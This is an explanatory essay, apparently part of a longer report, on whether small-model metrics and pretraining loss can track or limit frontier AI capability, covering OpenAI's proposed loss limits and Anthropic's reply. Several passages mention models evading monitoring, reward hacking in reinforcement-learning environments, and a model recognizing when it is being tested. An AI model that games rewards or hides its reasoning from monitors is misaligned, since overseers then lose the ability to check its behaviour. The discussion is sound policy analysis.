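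DataDecide directly tests the difference by using small models to choose training data for large ones. On MBPP and HumanEval, the small models were almost useless for this when Magnusson and colleagues scored them by accuracy. When they scored the small models by the probability of the correct answer, the models picked the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, even though the large models were still judged by accuracy. The smoother metric was therefore a useful proxy for solving the programming problems.

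On two mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, the same change barely helped. Decision accuracy rose above 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the large models by the probability of the correct answer. They leave open whether this change of target can be justified. It could be if the probability were useful in itself, or if further tests showed that it predicted success in still larger models. Without such evidence, a developer who wants correct answers should keep accuracy as the target and accept that small runs can't yet predict it.

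Hints make the small experiments more informative, but the target is still the large model's accuracy without them. A smooth metric can replace that target only when partial success has value. A tour 1% longer than the shortest is nearly as useful to a driver, so the relative gap measures something the driver cares about, but a proof with one false step may be worth nothing.

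## Pretraining loss as a yardstick for frontier models

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI developers agree on levels of pretraining loss that they would not go below until they could better understand and monitor their models. He published the losses of OpenAI's models to start the discussion, and Anthropic responded with its figures less than two weeks later. Developers rarely share these numbers, so this was a chance to compare loss with capability in the most advanced models.

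### OpenAI's argument

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A compression program can store an item with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text better can also store it in less space. A model with a loss of 0.99 nats per token could compress a 10,000-token file to about 1,790 bytes, while a model with a loss of 0.76 could compress it to about 1,370.

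Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques use what it has learned. If so, surprising new capabilities should come mainly from better compression. Loss would then measure progress whether people or AI systems were doing the research.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code, held out from training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

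Loss also has practical advantages as a warning sign. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, OpenAI argues that loss summarizes broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage of training.

Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and he says developers may not be testing for them yet. He also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before answering, can make the model much better at solving problems without reducing its perplexity. Partly for these reasons, he proposes basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements". One possible condition for passing the first limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's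 written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects this monitoring to become less reliable as models improve.

According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, the proposal came just after the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, probably because of AI assistance. Days later, news came that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

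### A bend in early 2026

METR then plotted OpenAI's figures by release date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, which covered 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

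Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend line. 凤凰网 gives the internal model's log-perplexity as 0.732. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from there to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the older rate, it would reach 0.70 in about one and a half years and 0.68 in about two and a half years.

The older rate averages two different periods. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, roughly the whole fall that the slower line implies from 2022 to early 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The newer rate therefore followed a long period in which OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

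OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that the company had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. The bend coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could have applied that research all at once, using computing power that had since become available. gw considers this the leading hypothesis but does not claim that it is definitely true. If it is right, the steep rate should not last. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of only about 0.05 a year.

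A plot of loss against release date is also not a scaling law, because it doesn't relate loss to model size, data or compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better data and methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by 凤凰网, says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Falling loss at a modest level of compute would point to better methods.

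A sevenfold increase in the rate also doesn't mean capability is improving seven times as fast. Suppose the loss floor is 0.60 and the excess loss shrinks as C^(−0.16), as in the earlier example. Reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 would take about 13 times the compute, and reducing it from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about 76 times. Equal falls in loss can therefore represent very different amounts of progress. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for this code, and the company may not know it precisely either.

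### Did capability speed up too?

One way to measure capability directly is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the technique for a related mathematics index. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers question j correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the models and questions together puts them on one scale, so harder questions can extend the scale when older ones become too easy. Epoch AI scaled this index for comparability with the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

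Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI and two other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time, so the best-known acceleration in capability occurred without faster improvement in loss.

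The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. METR's analysis put the acceleration in loss at 4 to 10 times, but 凤凰网 reports that the ECI did not accelerate as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from a note that three METR researchers published on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which affects their scores on the ECI and a second index, MCI, but not their loss. For example, capability could have risen steadily if models first became better at long reasoning and later at predicting each token. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note received less scrutiny than its usual reports.

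The timing also differs between companies. In a short post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up may be a later instance of the same reinforcement learning effect. The trend for the whole industry can therefore change slope because a different company has taken the lead.

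### Models with the same loss and different scores

In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, one of which is that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that happens afterwards.

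The table gives examples from his article, as reported by 凤凰网. Scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measured its models on its own code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that they also used different units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. A loss of 0.279 against 0.904 does not mean that Claude predicts text three times as well.

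Pretraining loss is inadequate for comparing models with different post-training. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three Claude models with the same loss differ in score by up to 10.5 points.

The same table also gives some support for loss as a yardstick. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. This fits the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, in which loss predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning among models that went through the same later stages.

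Anthropic's more recent models follow a much more regular pattern. These figures also come from 凤凰网, and the months are the dates of the internal models on Anthropic's chart.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
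| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss puts these seven models in the same order as their scores, except for one pair (ρ = 0.96). But the scores also rose over time, from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 186.3 for the internal model in November. Better pretraining, better post-training over the same months, or both could explain the rise.

The apparent acceleration in the Claude curve depends heavily on which points are compared. 凤凰网 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.025 a year between February 2025 and April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then to the November internal model. But in August the released Fable 5.1's loss was only 0.002 below April's, while an internal model's was already 0.012 below. Internal models appear on the chart before their release, so mixing them with released models makes recent progress look faster.

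### Separating loss from release date

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post of 30 November 2026, tried to separate the two explanations with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This made it possible to measure the loss of each base model and compare it with the ECI score of the finished reasoning model. The sample had 19 models with 8 billion to one trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted

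ECI = a + b·(log-perplexity) + c·(release date)

after adjusting log-perplexity for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient c estimates how much higher a model would score if it had the same base-model perplexity but was released a year later. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the best model today scores 150, then on these trends the frontier would reach about 177 in two years, while models held at today's perplexity would reach about 164. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models.

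That condition is very uncertain. Under a cap, developers would have a strong reason to move money and researchers into post-training, so scores at a fixed perplexity might rise faster than they did in the data. Ivanov raises this problem too. On the other hand, Shen and colleagues found that better pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective. The regression has no term for this interaction, so it could overestimate how much post-training would achieve if pretraining stopped improving.

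The date coefficient also includes effects other than post-training. Better training data can raise scores without lowering the average loss on general text, as it did for the models trained on educational web pages. Benchmark questions that leak into the training data can do the same. All of these effects would appear as improvement over time at a fixed perplexity.

The high R² is less impressive than it looks because the sample has only 19 models, several of them from the same labs. Perplexity probably fell over time in this sample, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of release date. Small changes to the method barely moved the estimate, but larger ones, such as using models from only one lab, sometimes moved it more. The 52% figure stayed within the error bars in every case. The ratio also compares different groups, since the 6.9 comes from all 19 models and the 13.3 from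 a trend in the best ones.

Finally, the sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump when developers introduced them. GPT-4o and o3 appeared less than a year apart with almost the same loss, yet their AECI scores differ by 22 points, about three times what Ivanov's coefficient implies. The regression may describe steady improvement within one approach to post-training, but it cannot predict the effect of a new approach.

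### Tokenizers and test text

A shared limit would require companies to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models therefore have a lower loss per token, so an unadjusted limit would restrict Anthropic sooner. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment would not be hard. Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove most, but not all, of the difference.

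A tokenizer change could also distort OpenAI's own curve. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not account for the new tokenizer introduced between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 on the new scale, making GPT-4o's 0.904 a clear improvement. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than it looks, and the bend in the curve less sharp. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer had changed again.

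The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the choice of text. OpenAI tested its models on code. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss may have fallen faster on code than on other text. Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement.

Ivanov checked the first concern using nine datasets of web text, code and other material, all published after the models' training cutoffs. Three mixtures of these datasets gave similar results, and the models' losses on them were strongly correlated. This is good evidence that using code would not have changed the regression much, but weaker evidence about the bend in OpenAI's curve, because two losses can rank models in the same order even if one falls faster. Only OpenAI can settle the question about the bend, by publishing the same models' losses on web text and other material.

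Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Every model was tested on the same code, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard file would partly cancel out when they are compared. A small sample from one company's codebase may still favour some models, such as those trained on similar programs. Another problem is that only a handful of models determine the slope after February 2026.

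### Would a limit on loss work?

Objections to the measurement have fairly simple remedies, such as a shared test set. It is harder to prevent developers from raising the loss on purpose. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.70 and makes it put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token at every step. The probability of each correct token falls by a tenth, which raises the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, to 0.805. The developer can restore the original model exactly by removing the token.

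An auditor would catch this trick, but the second drawback Kaplan names is that a company could use less obvious ones. In 凤凰网's account, he mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and using test text in a different format from the training data. Each could raise the measured loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it. By contrast, to lower a capability score, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

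Critics of OpenAI's proposal disagree about how serious this is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers could easily increase perplexity with only a trivial effect on the capabilities they care about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible metrics would be easier to manipulate, but agrees that developers could easily sabotage a model's performance on a known dataset. A secret test set would make that harder but would not stop developers from raising the loss on all text.

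Kaplan is also concerned that a limit would make training more dangerous. Companies could switch to smaller base models and use much more reinforcement learning, or move next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not apply. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek a high score in unwanted ways.

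As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit gave them misalignment scores, where lower is better, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining scored better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. The comparison also varies the base model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not show that more reinforcement learning makes a small model more misaligned.

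Lower loss also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which would leave monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models used as monitors to improve along with the models they watch. He thinks limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning would be more dangerous. Neither company has published an experiment directly comparing the two risks.

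Other critics think that restricting models is the wrong approach. Stein-Perlman notes that researchers would keep finding better methods during a pause in training, so progress could jump when it ended. He would rather limit computing power or require a delay before deployment. But a limit on the compute of a single training run would be less effective if methods keep improving. Kaplan argues that a company could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws. He thinks loss now reflects capability better than total training compute does.

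Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures, including a capability index after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The additional measures would detect gains that loss misses, but most require a finished model, so loss would still provide the earliest signal.
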